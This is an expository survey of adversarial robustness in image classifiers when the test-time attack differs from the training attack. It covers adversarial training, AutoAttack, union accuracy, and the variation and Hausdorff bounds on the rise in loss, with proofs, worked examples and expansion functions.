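# Variation regularization and bounds on robustness loss when the attack changes

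## Training against one attack and meeting another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, a classifier correctly identifies a panda in one picture but gives a different answer for an altered copy that looks the same to people. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error and found one that was hardly perceptible. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour.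 They then trained a network on altered inputs, which lowered its error rate on handwritten digits.

Training on attacked inputs has since become a standard defence, but the defender has to choose which attack to train on, and the attacker can use a different one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers that learned only from the previous generation of ads. How much worse does a model do when the attack changes, and can training limit the damage when nobody knows what the new attack will be?

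### Threat models and adversarial training

A threat model is the set of changed versions of an input that an attacker may use. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) represents it as a neighbourhood $N(x)$, a set of inputs attached to each input $x$. The set always contains $x$ itself, since the attacker may do nothing. Most research uses a ball, the set of all inputs within some distance ε of $x$ under some distance measure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses radii small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, so any change in the model's answer inside it counts as a mistake.

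Once the neighbourhood is fixed, a model $f$ has an expected adversarial risk,

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The expression is the highest loss in each input's neighbourhood, averaged over inputs.

Adversarial training (AT) tries to make this quantity small on the training data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as a minimisation over a maximisation. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the version of each input in $N(x)$ that has the highest loss under the current model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst versions. If the loss ends up small everywhere in $N(x)$, no attack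 within the threat model can succeed, but this guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside $N(x)$.

For a neural network the inner maximum has no formula, so attackers and defenders both search for it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at the input or at a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step that way. If the step leaves the neighbourhood, a projection moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. Then the search repeats. For a threat model that caps the change to each pixel value, one step is

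$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{N(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t), y))\big),$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and Π is the projection. Ten such steps per training image are typical.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the point of highest loss, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks they found were far apart, but their heights were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods rarely miss a much higher peak, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an isolated one.

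A poor search makes a model look more robust than it is, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can lower that bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons PGD fails. One is its fixed step size. The other is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the model is very confident. In one defended model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD made no progress until they divided the model's logits (its class scores before they become probabilities) by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers.

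Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
- The same search on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which works without gradients.

Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the difference exceeded 10% for 13 models. It has become the standard test for attacks confined to a ball. It does not cover warping or recolouring, so figures for those attacks come from simpler searches and are a little less trustworthy.

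### The attacks and the images

Experiments in this field use a fairly small set of attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

| Attack | What the attacker may do | Usual bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Change every pixel value, each by at most ε | 8/255 in training; 12/255 as a stronger test |
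| ℓ2 | Change pixels freely while the Euclidean length of the whole change stays within ε | 0.5 in training; 1 as a stronger test |
| ℓ1 | Change pixels while the sum of the absolute changes stays within ε, which permits a few large changes | Various |
| StAdv | Warp the image by shifting where each pixel takes its value from | 0.05 |
| Recolor | Shift the image's colours by transforming its colour space | 0.06 |
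| LPIPS attacks | Make any change that stays within a perceptual distance | 0.5 or 1 |

LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing their internal features in a neural network. It tracks human judgement better than distances computed directly from pixels. Two attacks that use LPIPS, PPGD and LPA, recur in the literature, and LPA is the stronger. Their threat models cover a large part of the others in the table, so they are demanding tests and also useful attacks to train against. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is AT with an LPIPS attack in the inner problem.

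Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a defender must not have used in training. Its eight core attacks are often plainly visible. Snow adds flakes, Wood overlays rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope scatters coloured polygons. Gabor covers the image with patterned noise, and Glitch cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each. Pixel coarsens the image block by block, JPEG perturbs its compressed encoding, and Elastic is a smoothed version of StAdv. Each attack applies a function $A(x, \delta)$ with adjustable settings δ, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and runs PGD on those settings within a bound rather than editing pixels directly. A study with human viewers checked that the images kept their meaning at medium strength, which most papers use.

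Nearly all the results come from three image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes, which makes it harder. ImageNette takes ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and its images are much bigger, typically 224 pixels square in these experiments. All three collections are small by current standards. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step runs a full attack.

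### Foreseen and unforeseen adversaries

In Dai and colleagues' terms, the source, $S$, is the threat model used in training, and the target, $T$, is the one the attacker uses at test time. The learner knows $S$ but not $T$.

The adversary is foreseen when $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$ for almost every input, as when a model is trained against ℓ2 changes of size up to 1 and then meets changes of size up to 0.5. A maximum over a smaller set cannot exceed the maximum over a larger one, so $L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$, and low risk in training guarantees low risk under the new attack. The adversary is unforeseen when $T(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$. In that case $L_T(f) \ge L_S(f)$, which doesn't limit how much larger $L_T(f)$ may be.

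This definition is narrower than common usage, in which any attack missing from training counts as unforeseen. It also excludes some obvious cases. For example, a warped image can lie well outside an ℓ2 ball, and most points in the ball can't be produced by warping, so neither set contains the other. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues meet the containment requirement by testing on the union of the source attack and the new one, which lets the attacker use whichever works. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) later dropped the requirement.

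Accuracy can fall drastically when the attack changes. In the 2022 experiments, a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes of size 0.5. It then classified 88.49% of unaltered test images correctly, and 66.65% under the source attack. When the attacker could use StAdv as well, accuracy fell to 0.76%, well below the 10% a model would score by always giving the same answer. The average over three random seeds was 1.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so the result was not due to one unlucky run. The size of the drop depends heavily on the target attack. When the ℓ2 radius was doubled to 1 instead, the same network's accuracy was 34.72%.

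The learner can measure $\hat L_S(f)$, the average worst-case loss on $m$ training examples under the source attack, but the loss that matters in use is $L_T(f)$. Dai and colleagues split the difference $L_T(f) - \hat L_S(f)$ into two gaps by subtracting and adding the expected source risk, $L_S(f)$. The threat-model gap, $L_T(f) - L_S(f)$, is the change in expected loss when the attacker moves from $S$ to $T$. The sample gap, $L_S(f) - \hat L_S(f)$, is the amount by which the training average understates the expected loss under the source attack.

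The sample gap exists because training data are finite. Ordinary learning theory, including its adversarial branch, bounds how far an average over $m$ examples can stray from the population average when the attack is the same in both. Under suitable conditions on the model class, this gap shrinks as $m$ grows. In the foreseen case, the threat-model gap is zero or negative, so a bound on the sample gap also bounds the total.

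More data of the same kind will not help in the same way when the attack is unforeseen. Both terms of the threat-model gap are already averages over the whole population, so even an infinite training set would not change the gap for a given model. The training examples also carry no information about $T$, because attack $S$ produced them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) developed earlier theory on unknown adversaries, but it lets the learner consult the adversary during training. Dai and colleagues knew of no previous bound on the threat-model gap, and they derived one from variation, a measure of how far a model's features move within a threat model. Two years later, *Position* (2024), a position paper on resilience to adversarial examples, still found little theory on when robustness carries over to an unforeseen attack.

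### Clean, source and union accuracy

Loss is convenient for proofs, but experiments mostly report accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Source accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the source attack. For union accuracy, the evaluator runs several attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

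Union accuracy can be far lower than the accuracy under any single attack. Suppose a model trained on ℓ2 changes faces three test images and three attacks:

| Image | Unaltered | ℓ2 (source) | StAdv | Recolor | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Ship | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Truck | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
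| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

Each attack defeats one image out of three, so average accuracy across the attacks is 67%. But each defeats a different image, so an attacker who can choose among them defeats all three, and union accuracy is 0%. If all three attacks had defeated only the cat, union accuracy would have been 67%. In general, union accuracy is at most the lowest single-attack accuracy and at least 100% minus the sum of the separate failure rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 100%).

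Real models show the same pattern. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested a larger network against twelve attacks after ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy was 48.66%, its lowest accuracy on a single attack was 6.34% (on StAdv), and its union accuracy was 1.31%. Adding an attack can lower union accuracy but cannot raise it, so union accuracies over four and twelve attacks are not comparable, even for the same model.

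## How feature variation bounds the rise in loss

A classifier's loss depends on an image only through the numbers the network computes from it. If no allowed change to the image alters those numbers much, the loss can't change much either, whatever kind of attack made the change. In a 2022 paper, Dai and colleagues used this idea to bound the threat-model gap.

### Variation and its origin

Write the model as $f = g \circ h$. The feature extractor $h$ turns an image into a vector of $d$ numbers, its features, and the top classifier $g$ turns the features into one logit per class. The variation of $h$ under a threat model $N$ is

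$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u,v\in N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big].$$

For each input, the maximum is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions. This distance is the diameter of the region the features can reach under attack, and variation is the average diameter over the data. Variation does not depend on the label $y$. Enlarging the threat model cannot lower variation, since every pair of versions allowed before is still allowed.

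The idea comes from domain generalization, the problem of training on a few kinds of data and then meeting new kinds. A learner might train on labelled photographs and paintings, for instance, and then have to classify sketches. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, defined the variation of a single feature φ across a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$ as

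$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E})=\max_{y}\ \sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}} D\big(P(\phi^e\mid y),\,P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\big),$$

where $\phi^e$ is the feature's value on inputs from domain $e$ and $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. For the label "dog", one compares how φ is distributed over photographs of dogs with how it is distributed over paintings of dogs. The variation is the largest such distance over all labels and all pairs of domains.

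Variation is simpler to define for attacks because every attacked image in $N(x)$ is a version of the same original $x$. Dai and colleagues could therefore measure the distance between the features of two versions of the same image, then average over inputs instead of taking a maximum over labels. Ye and colleagues could only compare whole distributions, because a sketch of a dog has no particular photograph that it came from. To cover the features jointly, they also had to take the worst case over every unit-length combination of them. Dai and colleagues treated all $d$ features as one vector and used Euclidean distance, which already includes this worst case because a vector's length equals its largest projection onto any unit direction.

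The pairing also gives a stronger bound. For a general top classifier, Ye and colleagues bounded the extra loss by a power of the variation across all domains, with exponent $\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2$, where $\alpha$ describes how well behaved the feature distributions are. If $\alpha$ equals $d$, the exponent is 1/4, and cutting that variation to a sixteenth only halves the bound. Their bound was proportional to variation only when $g$ was linear. The bound for attacks is proportional to variation for any Lipschitz $g$, a much weaker condition than linearity.

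Ye and colleagues used variation to choose among trained models. They picked the model that scored highest on validation accuracy minus a multiple of its variation, which raised average accuracy on unseen domains by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. The version for attacks can go directly into the training objective because gradient descent can minimize it.

In the original theory, Ye and colleagues gave guarantees only for features with enough informativeness, a measure of how well a feature separates the classes. A feature that carries no information about the label may vary little across the training domains but a great deal elsewhere. Dai and colleagues left the informativeness condition out of their version for attacks, so small variation alone doesn't show that the features are useful.

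### The bound and its proof

A function is $K$-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs never exceeds $K$ times the distance between the corresponding inputs. Suppose that the loss $\ell$ is ρ-Lipschitz in the logits, that $g$ is σ-Lipschitz in the features, and that the target threat model contains the source, $S(x)\subseteq T(x)$. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

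The proof takes five lines.

1. By the definition of adversarial risk, the gap is
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x)}\ell(f(u),y)-\max_{v\in S(x)}\ell(f(v),y)\Big].$$

2. The second maximum is at least as large as the loss at any single point of $S(x)$. Putting some other source point in its place subtracts less, so the expression cannot fall. The gap is therefore at most
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x),\,v\in S(x)}\big(\ell(f(u),y)-\ell(f(v),y)\big)\Big].$$
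This joint maximum pairs the highest target loss with the *lowest* source loss.

3. Because $\ell$ is ρ-Lipschitz, each difference in loss is at most ρ times the distance between the logits:
$$\le\ \rho\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x),\,v\in S(x)}\|g(h(u))-g(h(v))\|_2\Big].$$

4. Because $g$ is σ-Lipschitz, the distance between the logits is at most σ times the distance between the features:
$$\le\ \rho\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x),\,v\in S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big].$$

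5. Every point of $S(x)$ is also in $T(x)$. Letting $v$ range over all of $T(x)$ can only increase the maximum, and the result is $\rho\sigma\mathcal{V}(h,T)$.

Dai and colleagues state this result for learning algorithms as Theorem 4.2 of their 2022 paper. If an algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, a model whose target variation is at most ε, then the gap is at most ρσε with at least that probability. The probability concerns only which model training produces, because the inequality holds for any given model.

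None of the proof's five lines depends on the form of the attack, so $T$ may include warps, recolouring or added snow as well as balls. The proof requires only the two constants and makes no assumption about the data distribution or the design of the network.

### The two Lipschitz constants

The constant σ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the function applied to the features. When $g$ is a single linear layer, $g(q)=Aq+b$, σ is the largest singular value of the matrix $A$, which is the most that $A$ can stretch any vector. The bias $b$ has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives this result and also shows that, when functions are applied in sequence, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole. This is why ρ and σ appear as a product.

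The network can be divided into $h$ and $g$ at any layer. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues include every layer in $h$, so the features are the logits, $g$ is the identity and σ = 1. This division gives the tightest bound, because moving the last layer into $g$ would replace the distance between logits with σ times the distance between features, which is at least as large by the definition of σ.

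The extractor $h$ does not need a Lipschitz constant, which is an advantage because these constants are hard to compute. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that computing the exact constant of an unconstrained network is NP-hard. The easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is often too high to be useful. Variation measures only how far the features move near actual data under the attack in question. If $h$ has a constant $L$, its variation over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε is at most $2L\varepsilon$ and can be far smaller.

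The constant ρ belongs to the loss. Cross-entropy first applies softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get a probability $p_k$ for each class. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. As a function of the logits $z$,

$$\ell(z,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is $p_y-1$, and with respect to any other logit it is $p_k$. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

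$$(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{k\neq y}p_k^2\ \le\ (1-p_y)^2+\Big(\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\Big)^2=\ 2(1-p_y)^2\ \le\ 2.$$

The first inequality holds because the sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum. The equality holds because the probabilities of the wrong classes sum to $1-p_y$. So the gradient's norm is at most √2, and moving the logits by some distance changes the loss by at most √2 times that distance. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) and *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) contain the same constant.

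The constant √2 cannot be reduced, because the gradient's length approaches √2 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class. Elsewhere the gradient is much smaller. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) gives its length as $\sqrt{1-1/K}$ when all $K$ logits are equal, which is 0.95 for ten classes. When the model gives the right answer 99% of the probability, the length is at most 0.014. The bound uses √2 in all these cases, which is far larger than the actual length for inputs that the model handles well.

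### A tighter bound from the Hausdorff distance

The right-hand side $\rho\sigma\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ doesn't depend on the source. For a given model, it is the same whether the source is the clean image alone or $T$ itself, even though the true gap is zero when the source is $T$.

The bound can be loose for real networks. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, then let the attacker also use ℓ2 changes of size up to 0.5. To two decimal places, the network's loss was 0.93 both before and after. Its variation was 4.90, so the bound on the loss was 0.93 + √2 × 4.90 = 7.86, well above the loss of 2.30 for a model that gives all ten classes equal probability.

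In an appendix they give a bound that takes both threat models into account. It uses the directed Hausdorff distance from one set to another,

$$H(A,B)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{b\in B}\ \|h(a)-h(b)\|_2.$$

Each point of $A$ goes to the nearest point of $B$, with distance measured between features, and $H$ is the longest of these trips. The direction matters. When $B$ sits inside $A$, the distance from $A$ to $B$ can be large while the distance from $B$ to $A$ is zero. The bound is

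$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(T(x),S(x))\big].$$

The proof differs from the earlier one starting at the second line. Let $u$ be the target version with the highest loss. The highest source loss is at least the loss at any source version, so let $v$ be the version in $S(x)$ whose features are nearest to those of $u$. The gap for this input is then at most $\ell(f(u),y)-\ell(f(v),y)$, which is at most $\rho\sigma\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2$ by the two Lipschitz constants. Because $u$ depends on the label and the top classifier, the last step takes the maximum over all of $T(x)$, which gives the Hausdorff distance.

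Both proofs rely on being able to replace the worst source version with another one. The variation proof ends up with the farthest version and the Hausdorff proof with the nearest, so the Hausdorff bound is never larger than the variation bound, and it is zero when $S$ and $T$ are the same. The published theorem assumes that $T$ contains $S$, but the argument works without that assumption.

A learner who doesn't know $T$ can't compute either bound. Variation is still more useful for training because it has a counterpart that involves only the source. A learner can reduce $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$ and hope that $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ falls too, but this requires a further assumption about how the two are related, given by an expansion function. The Hausdorff distance has no such counterpart, since the distance from $S$ to itself is always zero. It is useful for explaining which targets are hard for a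 given source, namely those that move the features far from anywhere the source attack could move them.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-class model has logits $(t,-t)$, where $t=w\cdot x$ and $w$ is a vector of length 1. For one input, whose correct class is the first, $t=1.5$ before any attack. The source attack can change the input by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, and the target attack by up to 1. Since $w$ has length 1, a change of size $r$ can raise or lower $t$ by at most $r$. So $t$ ranges from 1.0 to 2.0 under the source attack and from 0.5 to 2.5 under the target attack.

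The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2t})$, which falls as $t$ rises, so the attacker pushes $t$ as low as possible. The worst source loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})=0.127$ and the worst target loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1})=0.313$. The true gap is 0.186.

For the bounds, we take the logits as the features, so σ = 1. When $t$ changes, both logits change by the same amount as $t$, in opposite directions, so the logit vector moves √2 times as far as $t$. Multiplying by ρ = √2 gives a factor of 2, so each bound is twice a distance measured along $t$.

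- **Variation:** the target range is 2.0 wide, so the bound is 4.0.
- **Hausdorff:** the target version farthest from the source range lies 0.5 beyond its end, so the bound is 1.0.

Following the variation proof line by line shows where the slack enters:

| Line of the proof | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest target loss minus highest source loss (the true gap) | 0.19 |
| 2 | Highest target loss minus lowest source loss | 0.30 |
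| 3 and 4 | √2 times the largest logit distance between a target and a source version | 3.0 |
| 5 | √2 times the largest logit distance between two target versions | 4.0 |

Most of the slack comes from the third line, which replaces the loss with a distance. The model classifies correctly throughout both ranges, so its loss is nearly flat there. As $t$ falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the loss rises by 0.26 per unit of logit distance, but the bound uses a rate of 1.41, which is 5.4 times too large. This accounts for all of the difference between the true gap and the Hausdorff bound. The variation bound is another four times larger because it measures across the whole target ball, although the attacker has gained only the 0.5 between the edges of the two balls.

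The variation bound does not depend on the source radius. If the model had been trained at radius 0.9, the true gap would be 0.05 and the Hausdorff bound 0.2, but the variation bound would still be 4.0.

When the model is confidently wrong, the slope of the loss is close to its maximum, so using the maximum slope in the bound adds almost no slack. Suppose $w\cdot x=-3$ on the clean input, and the correct class is still the first. The worst losses are then 7.001 under the source attack and 8.000 under the target, a gap of 0.999 against a Hausdorff bound of 1.0. The variation bound stays at 4.0. For a linear model and a ball, it is always at least twice the actual gap, because it counts movement in both directions from the clean input and only one direction raises the loss. The variation bound can be nearly exact when the attack is one-sided. If the source is the clean image alone and the target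 attack can lower $t$ by up to 1 but never raise it, the gap is 1.998 and the variation bound is 2.0, so no smaller constant could replace ρσ in general.

### Constant models and shrunken logits

Both bounds limit only the *rise* in loss. A model that ignores its input and always returns the same logits has zero variation, and its loss doesn't rise under any attack, but it is right only as often as one fixed answer would be. What a defender needs is a small value of the sum on the right of

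$$L_T(f)\ \le\ L_S(f)+\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T),$$

and lowering the second term helps only if the first doesn't rise by as much. Experiments with related penalties bear this out. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), training a network's internal representation to change slowly with its input gained almost no robustness on anything harder than handwritten digits when the output layer was an ordinary softmax.

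Shrinking the logits also lowers the variation without making the classifier more robust. Dividing every logit by 10 divides the variation by 10 but doesn't change which logit is largest for any image, so accuracy stays the same on clean inputs and under every attack. Béthune and colleagues use this fact to show that a limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself restrict which decisions a classifier can make. Dividing the logits of any network with constant $L$ by $L$ gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions. As a demonstration, they trained a network with constant at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with *random* labels. They also show that multiplying the logits by a fixed factor inside the loss has the same effect as allowing a larger constant.

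In the worked example, dividing the logits by 10 cuts the variation bound from 4.0 to 0.4 and the true gap from 0.19 to 0.05. But it also raises the worst source loss from 0.13 to 0.60 and the worst target loss from 0.31 to 0.64. The model is now less confident in a correct answer, and its robustness hasn't changed. On inputs that the model gets badly wrong, shrinking the logits lowers the loss without correcting the answer. For example, a loss of 8.0 at $t=-4$ becomes 1.17.

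A smaller threat-model gap, or even a smaller loss on the target attack, is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more robust. Dai and colleagues measured a source variation of 4.90 for a ResNet-18 after ordinary adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes, and 0.98 for one trained with a variation penalty. Source loss was higher with the penalty, at 1.26 compared with 0.93. Smaller logits could produce both changes, so they may account for some of the fivefold drop in variation. Accuracy under attack is the better test because the scale of the logits doesn't affect whether an adversarial example exists. Scale can still cause an attack to miss one that does, as happened with PGD in Croce and Hein's tests.

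### From loss to accuracy

The theorem doesn't apply directly to accuracy. Classification error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it never exceeds 1. But it jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct logit falls below another, however little the logits move, so no finite ρ can bound how fast it changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of provably robust networks, points out that a classifier that outputs labels can't be Lipschitz either unless it always gives the same label, because Lipschitz functions are continuous.

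Cross-entropy, by contrast, is Lipschitz but has no upper limit, since a model can be wrong with ever greater confidence. The variation bound doesn't need a limit on the loss, but other results do, including the theory of Ye and colleagues and the bound in the 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues, which estimates an expectation from a finite sample.

A ramp loss has both properties. It depends on the margin, the correct logit minus the largest of the others,

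$$M(z,y)=z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j,$$

which is positive exactly when the answer is right. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when it is at least some chosen γ, and it falls in a straight line in between. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, use it to study the sample gap under attack. They give it a Lipschitz constant of 2/γ, and for Euclidean distance √2/γ is enough, because the margin is a smallest difference between two logits and each such difference changes by at most √2 times the distance the logits move.

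The ramp loss is useful because it lies between two error counts. It is never below the ordinary error, and it is never above the error one gets by also counting right answers with a margin of γ or less as mistakes. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) relies on a loss of this kind to turn a bound on loss into one on the probability of misclassification. Here, applying the variation bound to the ramp loss gives

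$$\text{error under }T\ \le\ \Pr\big[\text{some }x'\in S(x)\text{ has margin}\le\gamma\big]+\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\gamma}\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

Shrinking the logits no longer helps, because the margins shrink along with the variation, and how far the logits move matters only relative to the margin they started from.

In the worked example the margin is $2t$, so the smallest margin is 2 under the source attack and 1 under the target. With γ = 2, the ramp loss is 0 under the source attack and 0.5 under the target. The variation bound on the rise is 2.0, which is useless because the rise can't exceed 1. The Hausdorff bound is 0.5, exactly the true rise. It also shows that the model classifies this input correctly throughout the larger ball, because the error on a single input is either 0 or 1, and here it is at most 0.5.

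The inequality is much less informative for the networks in the 2022 experiments. The target contains the source, so target variation is at least 4.90 for the ordinary ResNet-18. The last term then falls below 1 only if γ is above 6.9, so an input counts as safe only if the correct class is about a thousand times as probable as any other, even under the source attack. For the regularized network, with variation of at least 0.98, γ must be above 1.4, so the correct class must be about four times as probable as any other. Many inputs still fail this condition, since networks of this kind classify only about half of CIFAR-10's test images correctly under the source attack. The measured variations are also probably underestimates, because they come from the same kind of gradient search as PGD, which may miss the farthest pair.

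## Estimating variation under an attack never seen in training

Dai and colleagues used the expansion function to relate source variation, which a trainer can measure, to the target variation in the bound. Ye and colleagues had introduced this function for domain generalization.

### Expansion functions

An expansion function turns a limit on source variation into a limit on target variation. It is a function $s$ from non-negative numbers to non-negative numbers, with infinity also allowed as a value, such that:

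1. $s$ never decreases, and $s(v)\ge v$ for every $v$.
2. $s(0)=0$, and $s(v)$ approaches 0 as $v$ does.
3. $\mathcal{V}(h,T)\le s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ in the model class.

The function must satisfy $s(v)\ge v$ because $T$ contains $S$, so features can move at least as far under $T$ as under $S$. Condition 2 rules out a sudden jump, so if a model's features barely move under the source attack, they must also barely move under the target attack. Because $s(v)$ may be infinite for larger $v$, models with high source variation need not satisfy any limit on target variation.

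Condition 3 is the hardest to satisfy because the model class contains every feature extractor that the architecture can represent, including those that no training run would produce.

If an expansion function exists, it combines with the variation bound to give

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,s\big(\mathcal{V}(h,S)\big).$$

This is Corollary 4.4 in the 2022 paper, which states it for learning algorithms, like the theorem behind it.

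The function $s$ depends on $T$, so the trainer still can't compute the right-hand side. But $s$ never decreases, so lowering source variation can't raise the bound. In the 2022 experiments, a variation penalty cut source variation from 4.90 to 0.98, so $s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))$ fell or stayed the same for every target that has an expansion function, and the trainer didn't need to know the target in advance. If $s(v)=kv$, cutting source variation to a fifth also cuts the bound to a fifth for any slope $k$, so the trainer would need $k$ only to predict the loss.

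However, reducing source variation is sure to lower only the upper bound on target variation. Target variation itself can still rise, as an example below shows. In 2025, Dai and colleagues derived a bound that needs no expansion function, but it contains a term measured under the target attack, so a trainer can't compute that bound in advance either.

### When no expansion function exists

If the source and target are the same, $s(v)=v$ works. Now suppose the source threat model contains only the clean input, as in ordinary training without attacks. Each input then has only one allowed version, so source variation is zero for every model. If target variation is still positive for some model $h$, an expansion function would have to satisfy $s(0)\ge\mathcal{V}(h,T)>0$, but condition 2 requires $s(0)=0$, so none exists. An expansion function exists only if the class is restricted, for example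 to extractors with constant output. Their target variation is also zero, so $s(v)=v$ works.

Ye and colleagues give a similar example for domains. In the training domains, images with label 0 always have a red background and images with label 1 always have a blue one. In the unseen domains, the colours are reversed. Because the training domains are all alike, every feature has zero variation across them, and nothing in the data shows whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours.

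Even a proper source attack can leave the target variation unconstrained. In an example that is in neither paper, all the data sit at the single point $x=0$ on a line, and the source attack moves $x$ by up to 0.5 and the target attack by up to 1. Let $h(x)=\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, which is a single ReLU, the basic unit of most image networks. This function is flat over the source range, so its source variation is zero, but its target variation is 0.5. A large enough ReLU network can do the same around every image in a finite collection by staying constant inside all the source balls and changing outside them.

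Dai and colleagues leave open whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. Their definition covers every extractor in the class, and the example shows that, under this definition, expansion functions don't exist in general. The example is plausible because adversarial training lowers the loss inside the source ball but doesn't directly constrain the network outside it. In practice, it matters whether the networks that training produces behave better than the worst ones their architecture permits.

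Ye and colleagues answered this kind of question for domains by measuring how much features vary. They trained thousands of ResNet-50 networks with more than five algorithms on Office-Home, a collection of images in four styles. This gave them about two million features, and they plotted each feature's variation across the training domains against its variation across all domains. Some uninformative features barely varied in training but varied a lot elsewhere, so no expansion function could cover all the features. When Ye and colleagues kept only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15, an expansion function did exist, and it became flatter as they raised the threshold.

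Their definition therefore requires condition 3 only for informative features. Without this restriction, a single extractor that violates the condition would break the version for attacks. The restriction may matter less when the features are the logits, because training for low loss already makes the logits informative.

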